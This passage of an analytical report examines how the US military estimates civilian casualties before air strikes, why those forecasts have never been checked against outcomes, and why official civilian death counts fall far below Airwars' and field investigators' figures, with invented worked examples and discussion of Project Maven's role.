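The level 4 threshold applies to buildings, not people. It assumes that civilians are indoors and that the ground or the target building absorbs the fragments, which leaves collapsing walls as the main danger. The Joint Chiefs of Staff word the threshold in two ways, as less than 1 percent structural damage and as less than a 1 percent probability of structural damage. These differ, because a building that is almost certain to get a few cracks could meet the first but not the second. Analysts also need to know how a building is constructed, and they use average values if they can't tell.

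Level 4 has a known weakness in how it handles debris thrown by the blast. The Joint Chiefs concede that nobody has characterised the debris's effects, although forces in the field have found it to be a significant hazard. Level 4 also does not cover civilians in the open, so if there is a market or a park in the level 3 hazard area, the target goes to level 5 whatever the result for nearby buildings.

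### The casualty estimate at level 5

Level 5 is the only level that produces a number of people. For each affected building or outdoor area, the analyst calculates:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

A two-story house that measures 25 by 30 feet has 1,500 square feet of floor space. If a quarter of it is inside the radius, the affected area is 375 square feet. At a density of 8 people per 1,000 square feet, a figure invented for this example, that area would contain 0.375 × 8 = 3 people. This number is then multiplied by the casualty factor, which is the share of those people likely to become casualties.

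The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25. It is 1.0 for people outdoors, in a dual-use target, or in a building that reaches into the inner half of the radius. It is 0.25 for people in a building that reaches only into the outer half. The estimate for the house is 3 casualties with a factor of 1.0, and 0.75, rounded up to 1, with a factor of 0.25. Moving the aim point by a few metres can therefore cut the estimate by two-thirds.

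Analysts round only the total for the whole strike. Four houses at 0.75 each give an estimate of 3, whereas rounding each house separately would give 4. Analysts add to the total any human shields they know about and any casualties that specialists expect from a toxic release.

The density is the weakest input. It comes from tables that list the typical number of people in each type of building by day, by night and during special events such as religious holidays. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the tables for the regional commands. The tables describe normal habits, which wars disrupt. If displaced relatives have moved into the house and the true density is 24 people per 1,000 square feet, the estimate at a factor of 1.0 should be 9, not 3. A tent whose occupancy is unknown gets the same density as a poor family's house in the countryside.

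Analysts may replace the table value with better intelligence, such as surveillance of who comes and goes. The tables may also have improved since 2015. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that planners at the time used historical census figures, which he was sure were very old. He was later involved in work with a US university on using mobile phone data to show when people were in an area.

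The formula forecasts casualties, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff glossary defines as including both the injured and the dead. An estimate of 3 would be correct if the strike wounded three people and killed nobody, but comparing it with a list that records only deaths would make it look too high. The Joint Chiefs also warn against presenting the estimate as a precise "casualty count".

### The cut-off value and its removal

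In the 2015 method, the commander compared the estimate with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needed higher approval. The defense secretary or the president could set the value for an operation. If they did not, the regional commander could. A strike expected to exceed the value normally went to the defense secretary or the president for approval, unless they had delegated the decision.

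The value could affect the timing of a strike as well as who approved it. Suppose the house in the example has 8 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 2 by day, and the cut-off is 1. At a factor of 1.0, the night estimate is 3, which is above the cut-off. The day estimate is 0.75, which rounds up to 1 and does not exceed it, so the result is "low" with the restriction "Day attack only".

A strike above the cut-off value could go ahead with higher approval, and the commander still had to judge whether the harm from a strike below it was proportionate.

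Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force general, traced the idea of a numerical limit on civilian deaths to 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan. By his account in Defense Daily, a drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because the four people around Omar might be civilians. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, then wanted a number that leaders had agreed in advance, so that lawyers could not halt a strike within it.

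The limit was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the rules were relaxed at the end of 2016. It also varied with the target, and Gersten said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander. (Press reports describe much higher allowances for Gaza.)

Gersten also said that, as a deputy commander in the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to accept 15 casualties. By his account, Austin told him every time to do as he saw best. This is one officer's recollection, but it suggests that a strike above the cut-off value could get approval without much scrutiny of the number.

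The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018. A spokesman, Mike Howard, said that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful". David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and gives an enemy such as the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Garlasco saw little purpose in a limit on an estimate that nobody can trust. Whether the estimates can be trusted depends on whether the military has ever checked them against results.

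Others objected to the removal, including Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars. He said that having a number makes commanders think about people they cannot see, and that there is strong evidence that lower limits lead to less civilian harm. The article gives no figures for the effect of lower limits. The claim is plausible, but campaigns with strict limits may also differ in other ways, such as how much of the fighting is in cities.

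The US military sent Project Maven's first algorithm to the Middle East in December 2017 and removed the cut-off value from its doctrine the next year. This complicates any comparison of strikes before and after AI, because a later rise in civilian harm per strike could have come from either change or from neither.

### What the method leaves out

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the estimate assumes that weapons work as designed, so it leaves out malfunctions, unknown delivery errors and a crew's decision to change tactics during the attack. It also leaves out pedestrians, people in passing cars and other passers-by whose presence nobody could have predicted. At level 5, it does include crowds that intelligence can predict, such as those at a football match or a parade.

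The forecast also excludes secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off an arms store or a fuel tank, because nobody can consistently predict them. They can kill far more people than the bomb itself. On 17 March 2017 a US aircraft dropped one bomb on two snipers in a building in western Mosul, Iraq. The Pentagon's investigation concluded that the bomb had set off explosives planted by the Islamic State, and more than 100 civilians died.

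The general who approved the Mosul strike did not know that civilians were in the building, and bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The investigating officer said that the general would not have approved the strike if he had known. The snipers were real, so even a perfect system for recognising snipers would not have prevented the civilian deaths.

Some attacks need no formal estimate. The method does not apply to tank guns and machine guns fired directly at a target, or to aircraft guns and rockets up to 105 mm. It also doesn't limit troops' right to defend themselves. When a target appears suddenly, an aircrew or a soldier directing the aircraft can make a quick "field" estimate, usually spoken. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of the method and ask for a written record afterwards. Part of the harm in any war will therefore have no forecast, or only a rough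 one, to compare it with.

The tables also assume rolling terrain and soft soil. On flat, open ground the true radius can be significantly larger, so a low result could be wrong even if the analyst followed every step correctly.

### Why a wrong target does not show up in the estimate

In a footnote to the question about positive identification, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification", citing feedback from operations. This may be the most important sentence in the instruction for anyone studying targeting errors, but they do not give a number, a time period or a definition of an incident.

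The footnote does not give an error rate. Suppose that 1,000 strikes lead to 20 incidents, 12 of them caused by misidentification. Misidentification would then explain 60 percent of incidents but occur in only 1.2 percent of strikes, or slightly more if some cases went unnoticed. The definition of an incident could also affect the result. If it excludes strikes that kill exactly as many civilians as planners expected, mistakes will make up a larger share of the incidents that remain.

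Even so, the footnote points to a cause of harm that the calculation does not include. The estimating analyst only confirms that someone else has identified the target, and the 2015 revision reworded the question to make this division of work clearer. The process stops if no one has identified the target, but because the answer is only yes or no, it continues after a wrong identification exactly as it would after a correct one.

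Suppose a school of 1,500 square feet lies entirely inside the radius and holds 12 people. If it is recorded as a school, it belongs on the no-strike list and the attack should not happen. If it is recorded as shared by the military and civilians, the estimate counts everyone inside as a civilian, which gives 12 casualties. If it is recorded as a barracks, the estimate for the people inside is zero, because the worksheet has lines for surrounding buildings, dual-use targets and known human shields, but none for the occupants of a purely military target.

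A forecast could account for this risk. If there were a 10 percent chance that the barracks was really a school, the expected number of civilian casualties inside would be 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, which would send the decision to a higher level under a cut-off value of 1. The 2015 formula has no term for this risk, so a recognition model's confidence score would not affect the estimate.

The estimate therefore doesn't account for an AI system misidentifying the target, but the system's errors about the surroundings do affect it. If image-recognition software labelled a nearby block of flats as a warehouse, the analyst would use the population density for warehouses and the estimate would probably be too low. Estimators already rely on software. Defense Daily names the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, which the Pentagon says made the process more streamlined and automated.

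If the attacker struck the misrecorded school and logged the 12 dead as soldiers, the estimate of zero civilian casualties would look correct. Only information from outside the military's files, such as a list of the victims' names and ages, would reveal the mistake.

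## Whether the forecasts have been checked against what happened

Forecasts are well calibrated if they match outcomes on average. If planners forecast two civilian deaths for each of 100 strikes, those strikes should kill about 200 civilians. If they forecast none, very few civilians should die, and the simplest test of the method is the share of these strikes that kill a civilian anyway. The US military does not appear to have published such a test. Two people who have worked on civilian casualties with the Pentagon said, in 2018 and 2021, that it had never run one.

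### How a check would work

A check needs two numbers for each strike: the forecast and the number of civilians who died. Dividing all observed deaths by all expected deaths gives a ratio. A ratio of 1 means the forecasts were right on average, and a ratio of 2 means that twice as many people died as planners expected. When the forecast is zero the ratio is undefined, so one counts how many of those strikes killed someone. (A real check would also have to count the wounded, whom the US forecast includes, but the examples below use only deaths.)

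Here are 1,000 invented strikes, grouped by forecast:

| Forecast deaths per strike | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Expected deaths | Observed deaths | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Undefined |
| 1 or 2 | 150 | 110 | 200 | 260 | 1.3 |
| 3 or more | 50 | 45 | 250 | 200 | 0.8 |
| All | 1,000 | 165 | 450 | 500 | 1.1 |

The forecast total is close to the actual total only because errors in different groups partly cancel out. The forecasts were too low for the middle group and too high for the riskiest strikes. Ten strikes that planners expected to kill no one killed 40 people in total. Those ten were 1.25 percent of the strikes with a forecast of zero deaths (95 percent confidence interval about 0.7 to 2.3 percent).

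A check would also have to put strikes that got a "low" result but no casualty estimate in the zero row. A low result allows some risk, so a few casualties among those strikes would not prove the method wrong.

Misidentified targets would also show up in the zero row, because the forecast assumes the target is correct. To learn anything about an AI system, investigators would have to sort the ten strikes by cause, such as a wrong target, a bystander nobody saw, or a bomb that missed.

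They would also have to compare similar targets. Suppose that software nominated mostly houses, and people nominated mostly vehicles:

| Target type | Nominated by software: observed ÷ expected deaths | Nominated by people: observed ÷ expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Houses | 600 ÷ 400 = 1.5 | 150 ÷ 100 = 1.5 |
| Vehicles | 100 ÷ 100 = 1.0 | 400 ÷ 400 = 1.0 |
| All | 700 ÷ 500 = 1.4 | 550 ÷ 500 = 1.1 |

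For each type of target, the forecasts are equally accurate with and without the software. The software looks worse in the bottom row only because forecasts are poorer for houses, which make up a larger share of the strikes it assisted. Without a record of target type and of the software's part in each strike, nobody could tell whether the software or the mix of targets caused the difference.

### What doctrine requires after a strike

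US doctrine already calls for most of the data needed to check the forecasts. Staff should make a battle damage assessment, a collateral damage assessment and a munitions effectiveness assessment, which covers whether the weapon, its fuse and the crew's delivery performed as expected. The munitions assessment would help explain a bad forecast, because the estimate assumes that weapons work as designed.

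Under a notice that amended this doctrine in September 2024, staff should make a collateral damage assessment whatever the forecast was. Assessing only strikes with a forecast above zero can make the forecasts look better calibrated than they are. In the invented example, those 200 strikes caused 460 deaths against 450 expected, a ratio of 1.02, but that count leaves out the 40 deaths from strikes with a forecast of zero.

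Checking the forecasts requires comparing them with the collected assessments, and the records have had gaps. Congress required an independent review of the Pentagon's handling of civilian casualties, which the research organisation RAND carried out. The resulting report, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), found that the military's records could be incomplete and that forces could not always reconstruct an operation afterwards. Officials at one command told the researchers that it was not equipped to collect and pass on lessons about civilian harm. The research predates the 2024 notice, so practice may have improved since then.

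### The proposal to calibrate and the Pentagon's reply

In a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, Sarah Sewall and Larry Lewis called for the military to validate its estimation tools and processes with real-world data. Lewis and a co-author repeated the call in 2018 in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties*, writing that the process "has never been calibrated with real world data". They proposed a study that would match estimates with operational data and look for situations in which the model tends to be wrong.

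Lewis and the co-author pointed out that forecasts could be too high or too low. If they are too high for some kinds of strike, commanders hold back unnecessarily, and a better model would give them more freedom. If they are too low, recalibration would correct the error. The two also suggested that Project Maven, then new, could work on improving the estimates.

In 2021 Defense Daily asked the Pentagon about two pieces of estimation software, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine and the older algorithm it had absorbed. Spokesman Mike Howard replied that it was "generally not practical" to produce statistics that isolate one tool's effect on civilian casualties, because too many other things affect the number, including the enemy's conduct, the circumstances of each operation and the Pentagon's other efforts to reduce harm. Lewis strongly disagreed, saying that such statistics were practical,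 and also necessary because predicted and actual damage differ.

The two answers are partly about different questions. Measuring how many lives a tool saves requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, and Howard is right that this is difficult. Checking calibration requires only the forecasts and their outcomes. A weather service can check whether it rained on about 30 percent of the days when it forecast a 30 percent chance, without isolating the effect of any one instrument.

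Howard's objection is stronger once a check has found an error and its source is in question. US Central Command told Defense Daily that the method is not a computer program and that its tools depend on input from trained analysts. A forecast could therefore be too low because of the analyst, the table of population densities or the software.

The Pentagon also said that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, so internal comparisons may exist that nobody outside has seen. But Marc Garlasco, the former targeting official, told Defense Daily in 2021 that the Pentagon had not reconciled predicted and actual casualties in more than 20 years of working on the subject. He said that the military stopped sending investigators to the scene in 2015, and that without them nobody checks the expected deaths against the real ones.

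Lewis gave a more bureaucratic reason, which was that nobody in the Pentagon was responsible for this work and it had no dedicated money. James Mattis, then defense secretary, approved a review of civilian casualties in 2018, but Lewis said very little had come of it by early 2021.

### What the Pentagon has tested since

The Pentagon has tested the physics of the method. *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report on fiscal year 2025 by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes a multi-year programme in which engineers detonate munitions in the ground and beneath structures. They measure the debris, crater, ground shock and blast, and use the data to improve and validate the models in the estimation software. This should help with the debris problem that the Joint Chiefs of Staff conceded in 2015.

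These tests can show whether the collateral effects radius is about right, but not how many people were asleep in a particular house or whether it was the right house. Lewis's evidence suggests that errors about the occupants or the target are larger than errors about the radius. In 2021 Lewis described a systematic problem in which strikes on structures caused casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving the strikes.

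There is probably enough material to check the forecasts properly. The tools DOT&E describes supported about 3,600 uses of weapons in three operations between January 2024 and June 2025, including the 2025 campaign in Yemen. DOT&E is also linking a repository of battle damage assessments to software that records how staff developed each target. It presents the link as a way to make strikes more effective, but it could also help analysts match forecasts with results.

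The Pentagon still publishes a count of civilian deaths. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the 2025 figure of 153 leaves out strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Without the forecast total for the same strikes, that count can't show whether planners expected too few deaths or too many. If they had expected 50, the ratio of actual to expected deaths would be about 3, and if they had expected 300, it would be about 0.5.

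### How missed deaths make forecasts look accurate

Even a complete comparison would mislead if the death count were wrong. Lewis and a co-author explain in the 2018 article that aerial video may show several civilians dying but miss dozens more under the rubble. If the forecast and the attacker's count both miss a death, comparing them won't reveal the error.

The US military learned only after its March 2017 strike on two snipers in Mosul that it had killed 105 civilians. The general who approved the strike said staff made no informal estimate just before it because the snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres and earlier surveillance had indicated a low probability of civilians inside. Defense Daily notes that Central Command had conflicting information before the strike about how high the risk was. John Emery, an academic who has written about damage estimation, called the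 failure to make a proper estimate negligent and the harm foreseeable.

In a database of forecasts, the entry for this strike would be blank or zero. If nobody had investigated, the recorded death toll might also have been zero, and the strike would have counted as a success for the method. Lewis and a co-author cite Mosul as an example of outside reports surprising the military.

One such strike can also change the overall result. Adding it to the zero row of the first invented table would raise the number of strikes there that killed someone only from 10 to 11, but it would raise the deaths from 40 to 145 and the overall ratio from 1.1 to 1.3. A check of the formula alone might exclude the Mosul deaths, because the method does not cover secondary explosions, but a commander who wants to know how many people a strike is likely to kill would want them included.

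The effect of missing deaths is easy to calculate:

ratio the military calculates = true ratio × share of deaths it finds

| Invented case | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Deaths found | True ratio | Calculated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good forecasts, all deaths found | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Good forecasts, half found | 100 | 100 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Forecasts too low by half, half found | 100 | 200 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

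The forecasts in the last row look perfect but are badly wrong. The middle row is more dangerous if somebody acts on it, because it makes planners look twice as cautious as they need to be. If they respond by halving their forecasts, the next set of similar strikes will have 50 expected deaths, 100 actual deaths and 50 deaths that the military finds. The calculated ratio will then be exactly 1, even though the forecasts, which were accurate before, are now half the actual number of deaths.

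Lewis and a co-author argue that if the counts after strikes are generally too low, the estimates before strikes will presumably be too low as well. They call this a vicious cycle. It seriously complicates their own proposal, since calibrating estimates against undercounted deaths could do more harm than not calibrating them at all.

Uncounted deaths can also hide differences between types of target. In the hypothetical comparison of houses and vehicles, the true ratios were 1.5 and 1.0. If the military found 60 percent of the deaths in houses but 90 percent of those in vehicles, both measured ratios would be 0.9. Software that sent more strikes to houses would then seem no worse than people choosing vehicles, because the extra deaths under the rubble would not be counted.

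McNerney and colleagues cite a Joint Staff review which found that outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. If the military would have found only the other 42 percent by itself, a ratio of 1.0 based on its own information would really have been about 2.4. The true ratio would be higher if both the military and the outside groups missed some deaths, and lower if the military would eventually have found some of the reported cases anyway.

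A better way to estimate the share of deaths that routine assessments miss is to investigate a random sample of strikes thoroughly, using interviews and hospital and burial records. If investigators find 60 deaths where routine assessment of the same strikes found 30, the routine process detects about half, and analysts can correct the counts for other strikes. The sample must include strikes that were forecast to cause no deaths. Access is the main obstacle, though Garlasco investigated air strikes in hostile areas for the United Nations and argued that if the UN could do it, so could the Pentagon.

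### The offices that were to do this work

In August 2022, the Pentagon partly addressed Lewis's complaint that nobody was responsible for this work by publishing an action plan on civilian harm. A drone strike in Kabul a year earlier had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. *Tracking Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP)* (Hunke, Shiel and Voss, 2024) lists the plan's eleven objectives, which include reducing target misidentification, standardising data on civilian harm, and setting common procedures for assessments and investigations. None of the objectives explicitly includes comparing forecasts with outcomes, but together they would have supplied most of what such a comparison needs.

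The plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, along with cells at the regional commands to assess reports of harm. It called for 166 new posts, and the Pentagon had filled nearly all of them by November 2024. The planned data platform was the most relevant part for calibration, since it was meant to combine information from separate reviews and investigations. Hunke and colleagues interviewed some people who doubted it would be fully working by its September 2025 deadline.

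In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders about cutting the civilian protection programme. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that nine chose the option that preserved the most, which still cut 65 percent of the staff, and two rejected all the proposed cuts. A memo from Central Command warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth made deep cuts anyway. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration ended the programme months before the war in Iran.

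According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), the centre shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to 9 by the end of September, though some commands kept part of their staff. The data platform project ended, and the centre began looking at whether existing systems could be used in the meantime.

The centre continued to produce work relevant to calibration. In June 2025 it ran a week-long course on assessing civilian harm, which covered how to deal with misidentification and collateral effects as separate causes of harm. It interviewed practitioners for a classified study of lessons from the Yemen campaign. It also commissioned research on assessing harm in a large war, which found that assessors may need to assess overall harm instead of one incident at a time. That may be unavoidable at thousands of strikes a month, but a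 campaign-wide total cannot show which forecasts were wrong.

Some of the effort has moved to software. The centre built a layer of information about civilians for the Maven Smart System and an AI assistant that helps staff analyse such information. In one exercise, the assistant cut the time staff needed to validate the information by 97 percent. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports this alongside the loss of staff and of the records database. Faster validation could improve forecasts if it replaces old census figures with current information, but measuring their accuracy would still require comparing them with outcomes.

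Nine people could not investigate every strike in a war like the one in Iran, but a random sample would be enough to check the forecasts. If investigators examined 300 randomly chosen strikes with a forecast of zero civilian deaths and found that none had killed civilians, the true share of such strikes that do would probably be below 1 percent. If each strike took one person two weeks (an assumption for illustration), the work would take about 12 person-years. The centre's former staff of 40 could have finished in under four months, while nine people would need about 16 months, with no time for anything else.

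Rose and Allam reported that by August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the next month a group the United States had co-founded met at NATO headquarters, without an American delegation, to discuss protecting civilians in combat.

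## Why official and independent civilian casualty counts differ

The US-led coalition against the Islamic State accepts that it has killed 1,475 civilians in Iraq and Syria since 2014. Airwars, an independent monitoring group, estimates at least 8,264. The result of any check of planners' casualty forecasts would depend on which count is right. If planners had expected 1,475 deaths over the whole campaign, then by the coalition's count the forecast would be exactly right, but by Airwars' count actual deaths would be 5.6 times the forecast.

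The military takes a report of harm and searches its own records for a strike that could have caused it, while Airwars collects reports of people killed and then looks for evidence of who attacked them.

### How the US military judges a report

Reports of harm come from the military's own pilots and troops, and from journalists, social media, relatives and non-governmental organisations. In 2025, Africa Command, which runs US operations in Somalia, acted on six reports, all from outside the military.

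The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) describes the procedure for assessing reports of civilian harm, which dates from December 2023. A team called a civilian harm assessment cell checks whether a report includes the required date, time, specific location, and some sign that people were hurt and that a US operation may have been the cause. If something is missing, the team can ask the sender. The team then compares the place and time with records of US operations and can recommend closing the case if nothing matches.

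A wrong date or place can end a case before anyone asks whether civilians died. Suppose a bomb hits a house in Mosul at 1:30 on a Wednesday morning, and the strike log uses Greenwich time, which is three hours behind. The log lists the strike at 10:30 on Tuesday night, so someone who searches only Wednesday's entries will miss it. The rules tell staff to search a wide enough area and period, but let them decide what is wide enough.

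Outside information can change the outcome at this step. The coalition had judged reports of deaths in Tabaqa, Syria, on 21 March 2017 not credible. That October it asked Airwars for the locations, and Airwars sent exact coordinates for most of them, with annotated satellite images. According to Airwars researchers writing in Responsible Statecraft (2022), the coalition then found three matching strikes in its database and decided that two had harmed civilians. It accepted one death and one injury, far fewer casualties than local people had reported.

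Once staff have a match, a unit that took no part in the strike assesses it, using planning data, aircraft video, intelligence, news reports and sometimes interviews. The unit decides whether the strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians, meaning there is reason to believe that it did and no stronger reason to believe that it didn't. Commanders can order a fuller investigation or reopen a case if new information arrives. The Department of Defense's *Report on Civilian Casualty Policy* (2019) shows that Central Command and Africa Command already used the same standard before the 2023 rules.

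The coalition did not find most of the civilian casualty reports it assessed credible. By the end of August 2017 it had received 1,250 reports, of which 350 were still open, and had found 178 credible, about one in five of the closed cases, according to the official figures archived in Airwars' *Military Reports*. Of 68 cases the coalition announced in early 2022, it found 10 credible, 53 not credible and 5 duplicates (Responsible Statecraft, 2022).

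### How Airwars counts

Airwars' researchers read local-language news and social media every day and archive every claim of civilian harm they find. They group the claims into incidents by the place and time at which sources allege that people were killed or injured. Then they look for victims' names, photographs and video, and try to determine the exact location.

Sources often disagree, so Airwars gives each incident a minimum and a maximum death toll. Its *Methodology note* (2023), written for Gaza, explains how. If a source reports 5 deaths and later 10, Airwars uses 10. If another source reports 7, the range is 7 to 10. Airwars assumes a victim was a civilian unless a source indicates otherwise. If sources disagree about whether a victim was a civilian, that victim raises the maximum but not the minimum. For example, if four children and a man die and one source calls the man a fighter,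 the incident has 4 to 5 civilian deaths and 0 to 1 fighter deaths. Airwars does not count people missing under rubble unless a source reports that they died.

Airwars then grades the incident by how well the sources support it and how clearly they point to one attacker. The grades below come from Airwars' *Methodology*, and the death counts come from its *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* and *US Forces in Somalia*.

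| Grade | What it requires | Deaths, Iraq and Syria | Deaths, Somalia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or Fair | The attacker accepts responsibility, or two or more credible sources report harm and the attacker was probably active nearby | 8,264–13,360 | 91–167 |
| Weak | One source, sometimes with good detail | 2,397–2,821 | 89–98 |
| Contested | Sources blame different attackers | 7,879–12,584 | 53–122 |
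| Discounted | The dead were fighters, someone else was responsible, or no civilian harm was likely | 693–1,076 | 11–20 |

Only the top row goes into the headline estimate. For Iraq and Syria, Airwars excludes more reported deaths as weak or contested than it counts. In Gaza, it grades an incident Fair if a single source names the attacker, because local reports usually assume the attacker was Israel. Totals for different wars are therefore not strictly comparable.

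In Afghanistan, the United Nations sent researchers to the sites of alleged harm where possible and published a single figure each year. Piper and Dyke (2021), in *Airwars tally offers assessment of the direct civilian impact of 20 years*, note that this method gives more certainty about each incident but may miss cases that only local people reported.

### The gap in Iraq, Syria and Somalia

| Campaign and date | Deaths the military accepts | Airwars' estimate | Airwars' minimum ÷ accepted deaths |
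|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, late 2017 | 801 | 5,961 or more | 7.4 |
| Iraq and Syria, September 2021 | 1,417 | About 8,300 or more | 5.9 |
| Iraq and Syria, 2026 | 1,475 | 8,264–13,360 | 5.6 |
| Somalia, February 2020 | 2 | 71–139 | 36 |
| Somalia, December 2025 | 5 | 91–167 | 18 |

The 2017 figures come from Common Dreams (2017), the 2021 figures from Piper and Dyke, and the early Somali figures from The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The gap has narrowed mainly because the military has accepted more deaths, sometimes many years later. In 2026 the Department of War added eight deaths from a January 2018 raid at Al Baghdadi, Iraq, though the coalition's total of 1,475 may already include them.

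In Iraq and Syria, the counts differ mostly because Airwars includes incidents that the coalition doesn't accept. The coalition counts 1,475 deaths from 368 incidents, or 4.0 per incident. Airwars' minimum count comes from 1,561 incidents, with 5.3 deaths per incident. Airwars therefore counts 4.2 times as many incidents but only 1.3 times as many deaths per incident. The two can also differ widely on the same incidents. For those the coalition accepted in early 2022, it counted 18 deaths and Airwars counted 45 to 166.

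The official total of civilian deaths in Somalia is so small that a single case can change it noticeably. On 1 April 2018 a US aircraft struck near El Buur, in central Somalia. Africa Command announced the next day that the strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that two of the dead were a woman and a child, which The Intercept (2019) reported as the command's first confirmed case of civilian casualties in Somalia. After civil society groups sent more information, the command re-examined the footage with new methods, held more interviews, and concluded that a teenage boy had also been a civilian. This raised the official count for the strike to three, about seven years after the command had reported none. Airwars recorded an allegation that two civilian men died, as well as the woman and child.

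The official count for Somalia, five civilian deaths over 18 years, is too incomplete to test claims about trends, such as the argument in Shabibi (2026), *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, that Project Maven did not reduce harm there.

### What reporters found at the strike sites

The best evidence on how many deaths both counts miss comes from visits to strike sites. For *The Uncounted* (New York Times Magazine, November 2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal went to nearly 150 sites in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017. They interviewed witnesses and officials, photographed bomb fragments and studied satellite images. In three areas that the Islamic State had held, they tried to identify every air strike, and they gave coalition analysts the coordinates and likely dates of 103 strikes.

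"The Uncounted," a 2017 New York Times Magazine investigation, found that one in five of the coalition strikes it identified in Iraq had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes there, or about one in 157. By that comparison, the true share of strikes that killed civilians was 31 times the official one.

If one in five means 20 or 21 strikes out of 103, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 13 to 29 percent, so chance cannot explain the gap. The choice of places could explain part of it, because the three areas were built-up, while the coalition's 14,000 strikes included attacks on vehicles and fighting positions in open country. But even if only a tenth of all strikes hit places like these and the rest killed no civilians, the overall share would be 2 percent, still about three times the official figure.

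Rejected reports cannot account for most of the difference. By August 2017, the coalition had received 1,250 reports of civilian casualties and carried out 26,026 strikes in Iraq and Syria. Even if every report had been true and had concerned a different strike, the reports would cover only 4.8 percent of the strikes. The reporters found that 20 percent of strikes in the areas they studied had killed civilians. Many of the deadly strikes there had probably never led to a report.

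Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target near about half of the strikes that killed civilians, which would be around 10 percent of all the strikes in their sample. This share is only a rough measure of misidentification, because a real target might have left before the bomb fell or before the reporters arrived. But the strikes took place before Maven sent its first algorithm to the Middle East, so the figure is one of the few available estimates of how often the older, human process led to strikes on the wrong place.

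Their article describes one such error. In September 2015 the coalition bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul that belonged to Basim Razzo and his brother, killing four members of the family. The coalition had mistaken the houses for a car bomb factory and posted aerial video of the attack on YouTube as a success.

Khan later obtained more than 1,300 of the military's assessments through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits, and the New York Times published its findings in December 2021. The assessments cover allegations from Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military judged 216 of the allegations credible, about one in six. Khan found only one case in which assessors had visited the site, and two in which they had interviewed witnesses or survivors.

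The files also suggest that the military underestimates misidentification. It gave misidentification as a cause in only 4 percent of the cases it accepted. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The 4 percent figure also seems inconsistent with the Joint Chiefs of Staff's footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. The two may use different definitions, but anyone using official causes as data on AI errors would have to determine which is right.

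### Where the missing deaths go

The largest group of deaths missing from official counts is probably those the military never detects, such as deaths under rubble, because assessors rarely visit strike sites. In 228 US military investigations from 2002 to 2015, investigators inspected the site in 16 percent of cases and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 percent, according to a study cited by The Intercept. Africa Command interviewed no civilian witnesses when it evaluated 37 reports from Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019. Its spokesman, John Manley, said that staff lacked access to places al-Shabaab controlled and could assess reports in other ways. Central Command also visited no sites and interviewed no witnesses for the three 2025 strikes in Yemen in which it accepted that civilians were harmed.

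Some strikes are missing from the records that assessors search. The CIA neither confirms nor denies its attacks in Somalia, and Africa Command rarely reports ground operations, according to Airwars. As of early 2020, Airwars listed 204 US attacks that the military had acknowledged, or 280 including alleged attacks. If a CIA drone killed a family, military staff could search their own log thoroughly and still find no matching strike.

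Outsiders, by contrast, see too little of the log. The coalition's public statements usually gave only the nearest large town, and defined a strike as one or more attacks in roughly the same place. One "strike" could therefore be a single bomb on a vehicle or dozens of bombs on a compound, so the rate of credible reports depends heavily on the unit counted. In the official figures to August 2017, the 178 credible reports amount to 0.68 percent of the 26,026 strikes, but only 0.33 percent of the 53,948 "engagements" those strikes included.

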